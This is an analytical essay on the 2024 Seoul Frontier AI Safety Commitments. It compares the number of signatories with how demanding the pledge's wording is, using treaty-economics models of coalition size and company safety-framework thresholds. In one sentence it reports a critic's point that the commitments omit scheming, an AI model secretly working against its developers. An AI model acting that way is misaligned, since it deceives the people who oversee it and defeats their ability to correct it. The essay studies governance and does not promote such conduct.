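# Breadth versus depth in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

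## What the Seoul commitments say, and what breadth and depth mean

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge by AI developers. Each signatory agreed to publish a "safety framework", a policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the pledge on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, with sixteen signatories. Four more organisations joined later. The frameworks were due by the next summit in the series, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

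The list of signatories was broad for a field in which the leading firms compete hard and several of their home countries distrust one another. Many economists and political scientists who study treaties argue that agreements attract many members by requiring little of them. If so, a long list of signatories is weak evidence that anyone will behave differently. The Seoul commitments are a useful test of that idea because the signatories include companies, such as the Chinese developer Zhipu and Elon Musk's xAI, that had no published policy of this kind when they signed. The test requires a close reading of what the companies agreed to and exact definitions of "breadth" and "depth".

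### The announcement and the signatories

The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, names the sixteen signatories. Nine are headquartered in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu (China). The release presented breadth as the achievement and emphasised that there were signatories from both the US and China.

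The UK government added more companies to its official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. Until then, Zhipu had been the only Chinese company on the list.

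The text sets no penalty for breaking the commitments and does not provide for an inspector. After the deadline passed, outsiders checked compliance. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, relies on a civil-society tracker for its account of who had complied. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, describes the signatories as self-selected and notes that companies revise commitments of this kind unilaterally. By contrast, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a pledge six developers made at the White House in September 2026 includes independent audits.

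Some of the pledge's supporters acknowledged at the time that it was modest. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed it in the government's release but added that regulation would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said in the same release that the major companies had agreed on "basic safety standards", which could lay the ground for domestic law. That description of the text is fairly accurate, and it came from an adviser to one of the signatories whose participation most needs explaining.

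### What a safety framework is

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, before the Seoul commitments, and the first company policy appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated) counts twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

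Most of them are built around a conditional rule. The company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises certain safeguards if a model has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such rules "if-then commitments". OpenAI's policy, for example, has a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give them. OpenAI may not deploy a model that has reached this threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must have appropriate security controls in place during the model's development.

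The "if" in that rule is fairly definite, because an experiment can compare how novices do on relevant tasks with and without the model. The "then" is looser, because OpenAI judges what counts as sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a tighter version. A company would first state the maximum risk it accepts, as a probability and a severity of harm. It would then pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable test of the safeguards, and use risk modelling to explain why passing the test keeps the remaining risk below that maximum. If the safeguards could not pass, the company would pause. Few industries started with rules this complete, and the paper acknowledges that AI risk management is young. The comparison is still useful because it shows how much of this detail a commitment to "set out thresholds" can omit.

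Besides the conditional rule, METR found that most frameworks cover the security of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model, which anyone with a copy can run), the conditions for halting deployment or development, the timing of tests, some internal or external oversight, and a procedure for changing the policy. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) matches the numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text to the core elements of frameworks like these, and they correspond closely. The governments were asking the rest of the industry to adopt what a few companies had already built.

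### Breadth and depth

Breadth is how many of the relevant developers take part in an agreement. It can be measured by counting the parties or by weighting each one by its share of frontier development, and the two measures can give different results. The additions of February 2025 raised the count by a quarter, from sixteen to twenty. They probably raised the share of frontier development by much less, because Nvidia mainly designs hardware and the other three were small next to OpenAI or Google.

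Depth is how far an agreement makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it. The idea comes from *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), an article on international treaties. Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people thought. Downs and colleagues replied that the states might simply be signing treaties that were easy to keep.

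They made the point with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed musical education. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the wrong notes, finds about equally few in both districts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra with little time to practise will choose easier music. Until she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she can learn almost nothing about the cuts from her count. A high rate of compliance with a treaty is uninformative in the same way, because states choose which treaties to write.

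Downs and colleagues measured a treaty's depth by how far its requirements depart from what states would have done without it. They would have preferred to measure the share of the joint gains from perfect cooperation that a treaty secures, but nobody can say what the ideal treaty would achieve. They suggested two rough ways to estimate what states would have done anyway, which were to use the state of affairs on the day of signing or to extend the trend already under way.

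The choice matters a good deal. Suppose a country charges a 30 per cent tariff and signs a treaty that caps it at 20. The treaty requires a cut of ten points from the tariff at signing. If the tariff would have fallen to 22 anyway, the treaty requires only two further points. If the country then ends up at 21, in breach of the cap, the treaty has achieved a cut of one point. Downs and colleagues used the required figure, because compliance is measured against what a treaty requires, and warned that the depth a treaty achieves may be quite different.

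Both of these differ from depth on paper, which is how demanding and specific the written obligations are, regardless of what anyone does about them. In the example, depth on paper is the 20 per cent cap itself. A strict cap is shallow if everyone was already below it, and a vague promise could in principle change a lot if it led to real work at companies that had done none, though this would need evidence.

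The Seoul signatories started from very different positions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published policies of the kind the commitments call for by the time of the summit. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, said in the press release that the pledge would spread practices like the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted the year before. Signing therefore required little new from OpenAI, but it required Samsung and Zhipu to produce a policy they did not have. The depth of the same text can thus differ in practice for each of the twenty signatories. The effect of signing is also harder to judge because frameworks were already spreading before May 2024, and some of the other signatories might have written one anyway.

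Unlike a trade agreement with a tariff cap, the Seoul text contains no number for an analyst to start from, so the analyst has to judge its depth on paper from the wording.

### The eight paragraphs

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, reproduces the full text. It has an introduction and eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three "outcomes". The introduction contains the only commitment with a deadline, which is to publish a framework on severe risks by the French summit. Anyone could check this by looking at a company's website in February 2025, but very little else in the text is so easy to verify.

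In the same introduction, the signatories affirm a list of current best practices, including red-teaming (trying to make a model do harm in order to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased weights from theft by insiders, helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and researching societal risks. The UK government described the pledge as building on earlier ones, including the voluntary commitments that American developers made to the White House in 2023. Much of the list repeats those commitments, so it added almost nothing for companies that had already signed them.

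Outcome 1 is about managing risk and takes up five of the eight paragraphs. In paragraph I, companies commit to assessing the risks of their models across the whole life cycle, including before deployment. Under paragraph II, they set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, check whether a model has crossed them, and monitor how close it is to doing so. Under paragraph III, they explain how they will choose and apply measures to keep risk within the thresholds, such as changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights. Under paragraph IV, they set out the procedures they intend to follow if a model reaches a threshold, and proceed only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. In paragraph V, they commit to keep investing in all of this and to take account of emerging standards and science.

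Outcome 2 consists of paragraph VI alone. In it, companies promise to adhere to the first five paragraphs, to build internal governance for that purpose, and to assign roles and "sufficient resources". Under Outcome 3, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments (paragraph VII) and to explain what part governments, academics, civil society and the public play in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it (paragraph VIII).

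The Seoul commitments use "will" for the main duties and "should" for much of the detail that would give those duties force. Companies *will* set thresholds, which *should* have input from trusted actors, *should* align with relevant international agreements, and *should* come with an explanation of how the company arrived at them. The difference would matter in a legal text, but no court or inspector enforces the commitments, so it is unclear how much it matters here.

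The text also has gaps, even on a generous reading. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, regretted that the commitments do not mention scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) or the use of models inside the company that built them. Internal use could count as part of the "lifecycle" in paragraph I, but the wording does not stop a company from leaving it out.

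### Thresholds and the promise to stop

Three provisions ask for something that most companies had not offered before. One is a sentence in the notes to paragraph II: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Much of what companies usually publish about responsible AI does not meet this standard. Google's 2018 AI principles, for example, included a promise to proceed in risky cases only where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a very vague risk threshold. No outsider could tell whether Google had crossed it. To follow the Seoul note, a company would have to write down a threshold that its own tests could show it had crossed, and keep track of how close it was to that threshold.

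The next demanding element is in Paragraph II, which calls for a company to explain how it chose its thresholds and to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. An explanation takes little effort to write, but critics can compare it with the company's later decisions and with other companies' explanations. If a company has published an example of an intolerable situation, it will have trouble denying that the situation is intolerable when it arises.

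In the last sentence of paragraph IV, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep risk below the thresholds. Including development makes this stronger than a promise not to release a dangerous model, because even an unreleased model can be stolen or do damage inside the company. Keeping the commitment could mean abandoning a very expensive training run while rivals continue theirs. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls it "a strong pre-commitment" which ensures that preventing an emergency takes precedence over commercial pressure to deploy.

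That reading is about half right. The promise is unusually plain, and it uses the verb "commit", which appears nowhere else in the numbered paragraphs. But it applies only above a threshold that the company chooses. Companies also judge the risk themselves, since they may proceed if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. A company that sets its threshold far above anything its models can do will not have to act on the promise for years. The forum post makes much the same objection in its first comments on the text, saying that the commitments do not capture where the thresholds lie or whether the safeguards suffice. It describes both matters as "absolutely crucial" but also hard to write commitments about.

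### Where the wording leaves room

A company might avoid all of the commitments because they apply only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Koessler and colleagues point out that an otherwise identical 2023 definition referred to "*today's* most advanced models". Without "today's", the threshold rises whenever the leading models improve. A company that stayed a year behind the leaders would eventually have met the 2023 definition by matching the best models of 2023, but it could stay a year behind indefinitely without ever meeting the Seoul definition.

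Koessler and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier systems in mid-2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which made these models, were the same companies that had already published frameworks. Other models may also have qualified, but a strict reader could argue that in May 2024 the substantive paragraphs applied mainly to firms that were already doing roughly what those paragraphs describe.

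A company that used this loophole would have to announce that its models are not among the best, which would be awkward to tell customers and investors, especially just after signing a pledge about frontier AI. The definition also has some merit, since new dangers tend to show up first in the most capable systems. But whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen does not depend on whether a rival's model can do it better, so a definition that ranks models against each other will miss a dangerous model that is in second place.

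The introduction says that, because the science is still developing, the companies' approaches to meeting the three outcomes, "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", "may evolve in the future". Read literally, this fixes only the three outcomes, which are general statements such as that organisations effectively identify, assess and manage risks. Everything specific, including the promise in paragraph IV to stop, may change as long as the company gives its reasons in a public update.

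The clause makes it slightly harder for a company to drop a safeguard, because the company has to do so openly and give a justification that others can criticize. A pledge without the clause would have let it act in silence. Stelling and colleagues show that when a company revises its framework without logging and justifying each change, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adjustment from a retreat.

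The phrase "as appropriate", which occurs four times in the numbered paragraphs, gives companies a good deal of discretion. It qualifies the assessment of risk before and during training, the use of results from outside evaluations, the input of home governments on thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details with those governments. In the first case, it makes optional the tests that come early enough to prevent a dangerous model from existing. The other three cases involve contact between the company and somebody who might disagree with it. Paragraph VIII allows even more discretion with the words "if at all", because a company can satisfy it by explaining that no outsider plays any part in assessing its risks.

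The policies that companies wrote afterwards use similar language. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they studied used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as significant as pausing development, often without making clear who would decide. The pledge may not have caused this, since corporate lawyers often use such phrases anyway, but it did nothing to discourage them.

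Paragraph VII commits companies to transparency but exempts information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The exemption for risk is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model fails a biological-weapons test could help an attacker. Under the commercial exemption, the company itself weighs the commercial harm it would suffer against the benefit to the public. As Wilhelm notes in *AI Policy Corner* (2025), the text includes a remedy, which is that companies should still give more detail to trusted actors such as their home government, meaning the government of the country where they are headquartered. The twenty signatories have six home governments between them, and the United Kingdom, which announced the pledge, is not one of them.

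The commitments give companies the most freedom in choosing thresholds. Paragraph II does not specify who decides whether a risk is intolerable, and the rest of the text leaves only the company to do it. A note allows companies to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the setting in which a model operates, "and/or other relevant risk factors". A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, for instance that a system must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better founded in principle but much harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They advise using a risk threshold to decide where to set the capability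 threshold. The Seoul text permits this, but it also permits a capability threshold that is not based on any estimate of risk.

In some older industries, a public authority sets a common risk threshold instead of leaving each company to choose its own. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

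No such figure existed for AI in 2024. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observe that without a common definition or scale of "intolerable risk", any attempt to set thresholds starts from an incomplete premise. Their own definition is much wider than those in the early company policies, covering discrimination, economic loss and unwelcome changes in social norms as well as weapons and cyberattacks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations separately agreed at the end of the Seoul summit to develop shared risk thresholds, but the companies' deadline did not depend on the result.

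There was a real case for flexibility in 2024. Tests for dangerous capabilities were immature, and a numerical threshold fixed that spring might have looked badly chosen within a year. In the press release, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, praised the commitments for "offering flexibility to allow for change as the landscape evolves". Scientific uncertainty explains reasonably well the right to revise and the open list of ways to define a threshold. It explains less well the phrase "if at all", or letting each company decide when its commercial interest outweighs the public's. Even so, this discretion does not prove that the drafters weakened the wording to win signatures, and the text does not show whether companies such as xAI and Zhipu would have refused something stricter.

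### The same form, different contents

The companies had to decide much for themselves when they wrote the frameworks that followed. Most of the frameworks with capability thresholds include one for biological weapons, so these thresholds can be compared. The table paraphrases five of them from the December 2025 edition of METR's survey. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

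| Company | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (level "CBRN-3") | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it |
| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind (CBRN uplift level 1) | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
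| G42 | Someone with only introductory experience of biology | Develop a biological weapon |
| Microsoft ("High") | An expert, or a person of medium skill | A novel CBRN threat for the expert, a known one for the other |

These thresholds are similar, which has some value because it shows that five companies in two countries worry about roughly the same event. But their differences could determine whether a particular model crosses a threshold. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI. A company that used present-day search engines and chatbots as its baseline would find that each new model added less. Google DeepMind also defines its threshold by expected harm, while the others define theirs by what a person could do. A model might therefore reach one of these thresholds a generation before it reached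 another.

Other frameworks differ in the risks they cover as well as in degree. According to METR, Google DeepMind's covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in addition to weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Meta's covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code, and METR does not count it among the nine frameworks that contain capability thresholds. People could disagree about whether Cohere's framework satisfies paragraph II, and nobody is responsible for deciding.

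Every signatory to the Seoul commitments accepted the same form but filled in its own content. An observer therefore learns much less about what a party has agreed to from its signature than they would with a tariff treaty, where the parties negotiate the numbers and write them into the text.

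## What formal models predict about broad agreements

Most of the theory about broad agreements comes from economists who study environmental treaties. No world government can make a country sign a treaty or keep to it, so these economists look for self-enforcing agreements, which each party finds it worthwhile to join and keep. The Seoul commitments would also have to be self-enforcing, because no court or inspector enforces them. The models give a rough idea of how many companies might join and keep a demanding pledge, and how many more might do so if it required less.

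### Why few parties stay in a demanding agreement

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, derives the basic result from a very small model. Each party chooses a contribution, x. In a climate treaty, x is how far a country cuts its emissions below the level it would have chosen alone. For an AI developer, it could be the testing, security and delay that the company accepts beyond what it would have done anyway, so x measures depth in the sense that Downs and colleagues gave the word. A party's payoff is

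−b x²/2 + c × (the sum of the other parties' contributions).

Here c is what one unit of restraint by one party is worth to each of the others, and b sets how steeply the cost of restraint rises. The cost rises with the square of x, so doubling x quadruples it. The formula leaves out what a party gains from its own restraint because the party already allowed for that when it decided what to do alone.

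A party outside any agreement contributes nothing extra. Now suppose that m parties form a coalition and choose x to make the sum of their payoffs as large as possible. One more unit from a member is worth c to each of the m − 1 other members, and it costs the contributor b x. The coalition raises x until the two are equal:

x = (m − 1)c/b.

Each member of a larger coalition contributes more, because its restraint helps more fellow members. Breadth and depth would therefore rise together if no members left.

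Whether they would depends on how a member's payoff compares with what it would get by leaving. A member that leaves saves its whole cost and still benefits from the m − 1 members that remain, although each of them now contributes a little less, (m − 2)c/b. The table gives the results for several coalition sizes.

| Members | Each contributes (multiples of c/b) | Payoff from staying (multiples of c²/b) | Payoff from leaving (multiples of c²/b) |
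|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 20 | 19 | 180.5 | 342 |

In a coalition of three, a member does equally well by staying or leaving, and the model assumes that it stays. In a coalition of four or more, it does better by leaving. With twenty members, a party that left would save a cost of 180.5 and would lose only 19 when the other nineteen responded by cutting their contributions by one unit each. This is free riding, or benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any. The limit of three does not depend on the values of b and c. If the problem becomes more serious, members gain more from cooperating, but they also contribute more, and the two effects cancel.

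The number three depends on the shape of the payoffs. Finus (2004), *Modesty Pays*, gets two with a logarithmic benefit function, and Harstad cites work in which other functions support large coalitions. The number also depends on how far ahead the parties look. Suppose a member of a coalition of five expects that if it leaves, the remaining four will lose another member and settle at three. It would then get 6 as an outsider, less than the 8 it gets by staying, so it stays. For farsighted parties like this, Harstad reports stable sizes of 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20 from earlier work on payoffs of the same general kind. Seoul also has twenty signatories, which is a coincidence, but the result shows that having many members doesn't prove an agreement is shallow.

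*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) reaches a similarly gloomy conclusion with a model in which countries either cooperate fully or do nothing. In one example, each country that cooperates loses 4 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. If five countries cooperated, each would gain 11. But if one left, the other four would still gain 8 each by continuing to cooperate, so they could not credibly threaten to stop. In equilibrium, only two of the five cooperate.

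In another of Barrett's examples, each country that cooperates bears a cost of 149 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If 150 countries all cooperate, each has a net gain of 1. If one leaves, the others gain nothing by continuing, so their threat to stop is credible, and all 150 stay in. Barrett concludes that all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small.

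Those gains may be small because the parties would have solved most of the problem anyway. Barrett argues that this was true of the ozone layer. Banning ozone-destroying chemicals was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. The treaty's harder tasks were to bring in poorer countries and to stop production from moving to countries outside it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may have been in the same position as the industrial countries, since they had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. The pledge could therefore have changed little of what they did, even if the underlying problem was serious.

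### Lower demands, more members

A coalition does not have to require as much as its members would jointly prefer. Suppose that each member gives its own payoff full weight and the other members' payoffs a weight of w, somewhere between 0 and 1. Each then contributes

x = w(m − 1)c/b.

Repeating the comparison between staying and leaving, Harstad finds that a party stays if

m ≤ 1 + 2/w.

This gives the old limit of three at w = 1, a limit of five at w = 1/2, and a limit of eleven at w = 1/5. Lower demands raise the limit because a member's cost grows with the square of its contribution. If every member halves its contribution, each receives half as much from the others but pays only a quarter of the cost, so leaving saves a party less relative to what it loses.

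*Modesty may pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008) uses this reasoning to explain why some environmental treaties have more members than the standard model allows. An earlier paper by Finus works through two payoff functions in detail. For both, lowering the targets reduces total emissions until membership reaches its maximum, but the targets should go no lower than that. Even before that point, if no coalition exists yet, countries could in principle settle on a modest scheme that is worse for the world than an ambitious one with fewer members. If an ambitious coalition already exists, outsiders will join a more modest version only if total emissions fall as a result, because otherwise they would take on a cost for no benefit.

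Others have reached similar conclusions from different assumptions. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett requires every country to take part and then finds the contribution that maximizes their joint payoff under that condition. With a somewhat weaker assumption about rationality than usual, countries often do better this way than with a small, ambitious group. In *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* (2022), Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long model membership that changes over time and also rank broad, shallow agreements above narrow, deep ones, even though the broad ones do not last as long.

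Harstad attributes the little weight that members give each other's interests to pledge and review, a procedure in which each party sets its own contribution and the others then examine it. A party would like to offer nothing extra, but it offers a little more because it fears that the others will reject a package that contains a low offer. As the offers rise, the agreement becomes more valuable, and each party has more reason not to risk its rejection. The contributions end up above zero but below what the parties would jointly prefer. Harstad uses this to explain why 195 parties signed the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which let countries set their own targets, while only 37 took on binding cuts under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol.

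The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, much as the Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target. But no signatory could reject another's framework, so a company did not have to fear that a weak framework would make the whole agreement fail. Something else, such as the prospect of regulation if the frameworks looked empty, would have to keep w above zero.

A party may also join and then fail to do what it promised. To model this, Harstad supposes that if anyone falls short, everyone stops contributing for good. A cheat saves its cost for one period and then loses the others' contributions. If δ is the weight that a party gives the next period relative to the present one, it keeps its promise as long as

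w ≤ 2δ.

A fully ambitious agreement (w = 1) therefore needs parties that value the next period at least half as much as this one, while a modest agreement can last even if its parties are far less patient.

This assumes that the others always notice a breach. If they notice only one breach in ten, and δ is one half, w can be no more than about 0.18 under Harstad's formula. This suggests that a voluntary pledge can require more on matters outsiders can see, such as whether a company has published a framework, than on matters they can't, such as whether it ran the tests it describes.

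Barrett and Harstad disagree about whether cheating or staying out is the bigger problem. Barrett argues that the worst a signatory can do by cheating is to act as if it had left, so a threat that stops parties from leaving will also stop them from cheating. Harstad considers compliance arguably the harder problem, because a party that cheats keeps receiving the others' full contributions until they notice, whereas the others cut back at once if a party never joins. Harstad's assumption fits Seoul better, because the governments published the list of signatories on the first day, but a company could fall short for a long time before anyone knew.

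### An example with twenty firms

The numbers below illustrate Harstad's formulas for twenty identical firms. They are not estimates, because nobody has measured b, c or w for AI safety.

| Agreement | w | Members | Each contributes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and deep | 1 | 3 | 2c/b | 6c/b |
| Broad, with w just low enough to hold everyone | 2/19 | 20 | 2c/b | 40c/b |
| Broad, with w much lower | 0.016 | 20 | about 0.3c/b | about 6c/b |
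| All twenty at full ambition (not stable) | 1 | 20 | 19c/b | 380c/b |

Each member of the broad agreement contributes the same amount as each member of the narrow one. It gives each fellow member's interests about a tenth as much weight, but it has nineteen fellow members instead of two, so the effects cancel. The broad agreement is shallow only compared with the contribution of 19c/b per firm that the twenty would jointly prefer. Every firm is also better off under the broad agreement, where each receives 36c²/b. Under the narrow agreement, the three members receive 2c²/b each and the seventeen outsiders receive 6c²/b each.

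Lowering w below 2/19 only makes the firms do less, because all twenty have already joined. Once w falls below about 0.016, the twenty together contribute less than the three firms in the narrow agreement would have. Finus warns against weakening an agreement this far, and it is the main risk for a pledge that nearly every relevant company has already signed. If the Seoul drafters could have kept the same signatories with firmer wording, every unnecessary "as appropriate" reduced depth without adding breadth.

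The case for the broad agreement also weakens if some firms would accept a demanding pledge whatever the others did. Harstad calls such parties "committed". At full ambition, seven committed firms would contribute 6c/b each, or 42c/b in total, slightly more than all twenty firms contribute in the broad agreement. With fewer than ten committed firms, the members would still prefer the broad agreement, because in a narrow one they make all the contributions. So a government that wanted the most restraint might choose a narrower pledge than the companies would.

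Counting firms equally probably exaggerates the value of breadth. Suppose one unit of restraint by any of the three leading firms is worth twenty by any other firm, and everyone contributes 2c/b as before. The narrow agreement among the leaders is worth 120 and the broad one 154. Breadth adds 28 per cent, whereas in the original example it multiplied the total more than sixfold. This calculation leaves out any change in the firms' incentives, but it shows why the signatories' share of frontier development matters as well as their number.

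### When members may do different amounts

The models so far assume identical parties, and free riding limits membership. Another argument for the trade-off is based on some parties being more willing to cooperate than others. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom observe that many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their founders eventually hope to include, and argue that this can be a rational strategy. The most willing states can first agree to cooperate deeply, then admit others once they are ready to do the same.

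Gilligan, in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), illustrates the reasoning with eleven states that pollute the same body of water. State 1 wants the lowest level of pollution and state 11 the highest. The members choose one level for everybody by simple majority vote, so they adopt the median member's preferred level. If all eleven join, that is the level state 6 wants, but if only states 1 to 5 join, it is the stricter level state 3 wants. Every reluctant state that joins moves the common level towards its own preference.

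Gilligan objects that this result depends on the identical-policy assumption, that all members of an agreement must adopt the same level of effort. Some agreements do work like this. When the European Community adopted a common external tariff, some members had to raise their tariffs on frozen chicken. But the Kyoto Protocol set different emission limits for different countries. If limits can differ, state 11's joining gives state 1 no reason to pollute more, because state 11 wants a lenient limit for itself and gains nothing from one for state 1.

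In Gilligan's own model, a randomly chosen state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member. In one numerical example, four states would each like to emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would like to emit 2. If all five take part, the proposer, one of the four, emits about 0.51, the other three about 0.11 each, and the fifth 1.34. If the four leave the fifth state out, it still emits 2, and the other three emit 0.33 each. Total pollution is 2.18 with five members and 3.47 with four. The other three accept lower limits when the fifth state, the least willing, is included because they get its cut in return.

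Gilligan acknowledges a weakness in the example. The fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without contributing. It signs only because the model requires unanimity, so one refusal blocks the treaty and sends everyone back to negotiate. Gilligan therefore answers the argument that reluctant members lead willing ones to commit to less, but not the argument about free riding, because letting members contribute different amounts does not by itself stop a party from preferring to contribute nothing.

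Harstad also notes that when parties differ, an agreement can work better if their contributions differ too. Suppose b and c are both 1, three eager firms are willing to contribute 2 each, and seventeen reluctant firms are willing to contribute 1 each. The eager firms get 2 each if they act without the others, 18.5 if all twenty firms contribute 1, and 19 if each firm contributes what it is willing to. The reluctant firms gain more from this last arrangement than the eager ones do, getting 21.5 each instead of the 18.5 they get when all contribute 1.

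The Seoul commitments combine the two cases. All twenty companies signed the same text, so the least willing signatory could in principle have weakened the wording for everyone. But each company sets its own thresholds and safeguards, and nothing in the text requires Anthropic to loosen its thresholds because Samsung has signed. Any trade-off should therefore appear more in the common text than in the companies' frameworks. The signatories would come closer to the eleven-state case if they tried to agree on a single threshold for intolerable risk, because one strict enough to satisfy the most cautious company might lead others to withdraw.

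In Gilligan's model, however, the proposer sets each state's limit as strictly as that state will accept, whereas at Seoul each company set its own limit and nobody bargained over it. This removes the pressure on willing companies to do less, but also most of the pressure on reluctant ones to do more.

### How well the models fit Seoul

The models assume that each party gains only from what the others do in return, which fits the Seoul commitments poorly. In Harstad's basic model, a country joins because the other members then contribute more. The Seoul text has no such arrangement, so the original sixteen companies did not have to do anything more when Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

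*Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) analyses agreements of this kind, in which each member's obligation stays the same however many others join. With ordinary preferences, nobody joins an agreement that requires real effort, because a party that stays out still benefits from everything the others contribute and avoids contributing itself. If this applied to Seoul, twenty signatures would mean either that the pledge had no depth or that the companies got something from signing itself. Some companies may also have feared that their refusal would lead others to refuse, which would restore part of the incentive to join.

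Harstad and Kessler study one private gain from signing a treaty, which is the power to bind one's successors. Governments often want future governments to protect the environment but prefer to delay the effort themselves. A treaty lets them commit the next government, especially if it takes effect only after a delay. In their formula, if governments give everything after the present 80 per cent of the weight they otherwise would, every country will sign a treaty that requires up to 50 per cent more effort than each would make alone. A company's leaders might have a similar motive if they expected commercial pressure to grow, and the Seoul commitments also allowed a delay, of almost nine months, before a framework was due. But a company can revise its framework whenever it likes as long as it explains why, so the pledge binds later leaders only weakly.

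Reputation is a more obvious private gain. Finus reviews models in which countries suffer from staying outside a treaty, and suffer more as more countries join. These models predict larger coalitions, but Finus thinks the assumption almost guarantees this result, and doubts that reputation is strong enough in practice, given that the United States withdrew from Kyoto. Other models in the review link a treaty to a benefit only for members, such as a trade agreement. Such links are rare among large groups because they are complicated to negotiate and because it is hard to exclude a country from trade for not signing an environmental treaty. A summit invitation is easier to withhold than trade, but is worth less.

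Harstad's model can be extended to include a private gain from signing, s. If the others' contributions do not depend on who signs, a company will sign when s is at least b x²/2, the cost of the effort. The deepest pledge it will accept is then x = √(2s/b), so a company with four times as much to gain and the same b will accept twice the depth. If a single x applies to all, keeping the company with the least to gain relative to its costs in the agreement limits the depth for everyone, whereas if companies can choose their own x, that company limits only its own pledge. Gilligan's point about different levels therefore holds here too, though for a different reason.

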